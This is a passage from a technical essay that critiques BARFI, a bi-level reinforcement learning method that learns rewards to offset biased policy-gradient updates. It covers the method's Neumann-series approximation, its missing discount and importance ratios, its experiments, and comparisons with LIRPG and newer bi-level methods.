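For the robot that cannot distinguish the dock from the shelf, let x be the learned reward for the light box. With an inner discount of 0.9, the expected biased update is

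U = x + 3 − 5.43ℓ,

so H = −5.43, A = 1 and dℓ/dx = 0.184. At x = 1, the robot settles at ℓ ≈ 0.74, where the gradient of the undiscounted return J is −0.42. The outer gradient is −0.42 · 0.184 ≈ −0.077, so the outer loop lowers x. It stops at x = 0.62, the same compensating reward as in the hand calculation.

A neural network's H is far too large to compute and invert. BARFI approximates the inverse with a Neumann series, the matrix version of a geometric series. With M = −H, which has positive eigenvalues at a well-behaved maximum,

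M⁻¹ = η [I + (I − ηM) + (I − ηM)² + …],

provided that η is small enough for the powers to shrink. Automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by M without storing M, so the time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

Gupta and colleagues stop after six terms and use η = 0.0005 in three of their four environments. In a direction where M has eigenvalue m, six terms recover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηm)⁶ of the inverse. With η = 0.0005, this fraction is 98% for m = 1,000, 26% for m = 100 and 0.3% for m = 1. The approximation underweights directions in which M has small eigenvalues, so it can change the direction of the outer gradient as well as its length.

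The method also requires the final policy to change smoothly with the reward. In Nota and Thomas's pessimal example, the return jumps from worst to best as the potential c passes 1 and is flat on both sides, so its gradient doesn't show which way to change c. Gupta and colleagues suggest adding an L2 penalty on the policy parameters to the inner loop. In the pessimal example, subtracting 0.25θ from the update makes learning stop at p ≈ 0.21 instead of 0 when c = 0, and the final p then rises gradually with c. But the penalty keeps good policies from becoming fully deterministic.

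### The outer loop also omits the outer discount

The derivation assumes that v is the true gradient of the primary return, but the pseudocode estimates v with the discount-dropped update for the primary reward.

For the robot with a task discount of 0.9, this estimate of v, used in place of the exact gradient, is 4 − 5.43ℓ. At x = 1, the estimate is zero where the inner loop stops, so the outer loop leaves x unchanged. If x starts at the correct compensating reward of 0.62, the estimate is +0.38, and the outer loop raises x back to 1.

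The same thing happens in any task where the inner loop learns from the current policy's data and starts with the primary reward and the task's own discount. The inner loop stops where the discount-dropped update is zero. The outer loop evaluates the same formula at the same policy, so nothing changes except through the penalty on g. The outcome can be worse with the L2 penalty. In the pessimal example, the biased estimate of v is negative, so an outer loop that used the task's discount of 0 would lower c and push p further towards 0.

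This flaw may not have affected the published experiments. Gupta and colleagues state that they evaluated all outer returns without discounting. If this includes the returns in v, then γᵗ was 1 and v was an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J. The outer loop could then correct for discounting in the inner loop, as it does for the robot above. But the outer loop was then maximising J, whereas the proof about the missing outer discount concerns J_γ.

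### The inner loop reuses old trajectories

Missing importance ratios affect the two loops differently. BARFI collects three new episodes with the current policy for each outer update, so v needs no ratios. The inner loop then takes 15 steps without ratios on episodes drawn from a buffer of past data. In CartPole, the buffer size was 10,000, so most of the data could come from much older policies.

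The inner loop is therefore an uncorrected off-policy learner, even when the comparison algorithm, REINFORCE, learns from fresh data. The learned reward has to compensate for a bias that BARFI itself introduces, and in simple cases it can. In the earlier two-action example, the primary return estimated from fresh data would rise as the policy took a₁ less often, so the outer loop would increase the constant it subtracts from both rewards until the policy switched to a₂. With only a fixed log, however, BARFI could not estimate v without using importance ratios itself.

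The formula for H holds the data fixed when the policy changes. This is correct for the off-policy inner loop here, which learns from a stored buffer. An on-policy inner loop would need another term because its data change with the policy.

The implementation also restricts the reward more than the theory does. In three environments, φ₁ depends on the state but not on the action, so the learned reward can favour one action over another in the same state only through the primary or auxiliary reward. At g = 0, the proofs require a reward proportional to the action values. The implementation cannot represent such a reward in a grid world where only reaching the goal earns a primary reward and the hint depends only on the state.

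### What the experiments test

The main experiments test whether BARFI can use good hints and ignore bad ones. The CartPole hints are the good and bad action bonuses from the earlier shaping test. In Mountain Car, the hint rewards either following a policy known to work or moving at high speed, which is only partly helpful. The table gives the average primary return.

| Task and hint | BARFI | Hint added directly | Hint used for shaping |
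|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good | 487.2 | 498.9 | 8.98 |
| CartPole, bad | 475.5 | 9.04 | 500 |
| Mountain Car, good | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mountain Car, partly helpful | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI is the only method that does well in both CartPole tests, though it is not the best in either. This helps a designer who does not know whether a hint is good. In a grid world with a bonus of 50 for entering the centre, BARFI learned to penalise the centre, while ordinary REINFORCE learned to circle around it and collect the bonus.

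The fourth environment, HalfCheetah, is a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward and is penalized for the force it uses. With the standard penalty, both BARFI and the ordinary algorithms learned to run. Over 15 runs with a penalty four times as large, only BARFI and a variant that differentiates through every inner step made progress. The discount was fixed, and the learned reward had two adjustable numbers, a constant and the weight on the penalty. Lowering that weight undoes the designer's mistake of penalizing force too heavily, but two numbers that are the same in every state cannot restore a discount that differs between states. The constant might offset part of the bias from the missing ratios, as subtracting a constant did in the two-action example, but the experiment does not test this.

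None of these experiments isolates the effect of the missing outer discount or importance ratios. The comparison algorithms all received the hint in some form, so the results do not show whether BARFI beats the same biased algorithm trained on the primary reward alone. A direct test would compare a biased algorithm trained on the primary reward, the same algorithm trained on a learned reward, and a corrected algorithm trained on the primary reward.

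The appendix does not fill this gap. It covers a hint that misleads the agent only near the start, the discounts that BARFI learned, and BARFI's sensitivity to its settings. The closest thing to a test is a plot of how the final policy's performance depends on the rewards for two actions in a three-action task, where most of the data come from one action and the update uses no importance ratios. Changing the rewards changes where the biased update ends, but the plot includes no corrected update for comparison.

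### Learned intrinsic rewards

Other methods learn a reward without any hint. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) adds a learned "intrinsic" reward to the primary one. Its algorithm, LIRPG, takes one policy step on the sum and then differentiates that step with respect to the intrinsic reward's parameters. The outer gradient contains no inverse matrix and is proportional to vA, as is the first term of BARFI's Neumann series. Gupta and colleagues criticise methods of this kind because a few inner steps may be a poor guide to where training ends. However, their own approximation uses only six terms, so it stays close to the one-step version in directions where M is small.

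To save data, LIRPG estimates v from the episode it collected before the policy step and corrects with only the current action's importance ratio. Since the two policies are one step apart, the omitted ratios should be close to 1. Zheng and colleagues also omit γᵗ from the gradient of the discounted return in both loops, which is a more lasting problem. LIRPG's outer loop therefore has the same bias as its inner loop, as BARFI's does when its outer return is discounted.

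They tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game, and on simulated robots. It improved performance on most tasks. On Atari, they searched over six values of one extra setting and four of another and plotted the best results, while the comparison agent kept its standard settings, so some of the gain may come from that selection. They compared only overall performance, so the experiments cannot show whether the learned rewards offset a bias, encouraged exploration or simply gave more frequent feedback.

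### Newer bi-level methods

Research on bi-level problems, in which one optimisation is nested inside another, has grown in reinforcement learning. Much of the recent theory concerns a different inner loop from BARFI's. For example, *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward shaping as a bi-level problem in which the lower level returns an optimal policy for the shaped reward and the upper level evaluates that policy by the original reward. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) also assumes that the lower level is solved optimally, but its lower-level objective includes a bonus for randomness.

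If the lower level returned an optimal policy for any reward it received, the original reward would already be one of the best choices, though shaping could still speed up learning. A compensating reward is needed only because the inner algorithm reaches a policy that is not optimal for its reward. BARFI's formulation allows for this by defining the inner result as whatever policy the algorithm converges to. Guarantees that assume exact inner solutions therefore do not carry over to biased ones. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, puts BARFI and LIRPG in the same guarantee class as a 2020 method for tuning shaping weights, which has no theorem showing that it preserves the optimal policy.

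Even with exact inner solutions, bi-level learning needs a lot of data. In *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zheng, King and Lu (2026) avoid the implicit gradient and need a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the target accuracy, so halving ε requires about eight times as many samples. They say this matches the best known rate for bi-level problems with a single inner policy.

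Some methods treat the inner loop more like a black box. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) randomises the upper-level choice and computes an unbiased estimate of the upper-level gradient without differentiating through the lower-level updates. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores trained policies on validation environments and uses an evolutionary search to improve the reward. The reward is meant to help policies perform well in new environments, not to offset a biased update.

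But scoring finished policies also helps with compensation, because the average return over complete episodes is an unbiased estimate of J, whatever was wrong with the update that produced the policy. For the robot, such a search could find x = 0.62 by training with several values of x and measuring the return each time. The search needs a new training run for every candidate reward, which is practical for one or two numbers but not for a network with thousands of parameters.

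The outer level can use an objective other than return. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) learns a reward for training a generative model and evaluates that reward by how likely the trained model makes the observed data. This can be useful when nobody has specified a primary reward, but then there is no primary return to use in checking for bias.

### Cost compared with repairing the update

A direct correction for the missing outer discount needs only a stored time step or one extra network. BARFI needs a learned reward, a second optimisation loop, second derivatives of the inner objective and new episodes for every outer update. It has 14 listed settings for the grid world, compared with four for REINFORCE, and its results were sensitive to the learning rates for the policy and the reward. Gupta and colleagues report about 15 to 16 CPU-years of computation for all their experiments, including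 5 to 6 for HalfCheetah. These totals include the algorithms BARFI was compared with, so they can't be used to work out how much computation one BARFI run takes.

BARFI also requires assumptions that a direct correction avoids. The inner loop must converge, although in practice it takes only 15 steps between outer updates. H must be invertible, and the family of rewards must include one that compensates for the bias.

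BARFI needs an estimate of v, the gradient of the primary return at the current policy. A repaired algorithm would follow this same gradient, so a designer who can estimate it without bias could use it to update the policy directly. Using it to learn a reward instead makes sense only if this has another benefit, such as more use of old data or faster learning from hints. If the estimate of v is biased, the learned reward will be biased too.

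BARFI requires the derivatives of the inner update, and a designer with that much access to the learning algorithm can usually add the missing factor instead of learning a reward to compensate for it. A designer with no access to the algorithm's internals can learn a compensating reward only through black-box search.

Changing the reward can still be the more useful fix when the agent has other limits. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a Q-learning agent had to swing up a two-link arm, using grids of adjustable resolution to estimate values. Adding the height of the arm's tip to the reward helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and from many starting points it helped more than tuning the resolution. It gives the agent feedback on its progress long before it reaches the goal, which restoring a missing discount or importance ratio would not do.
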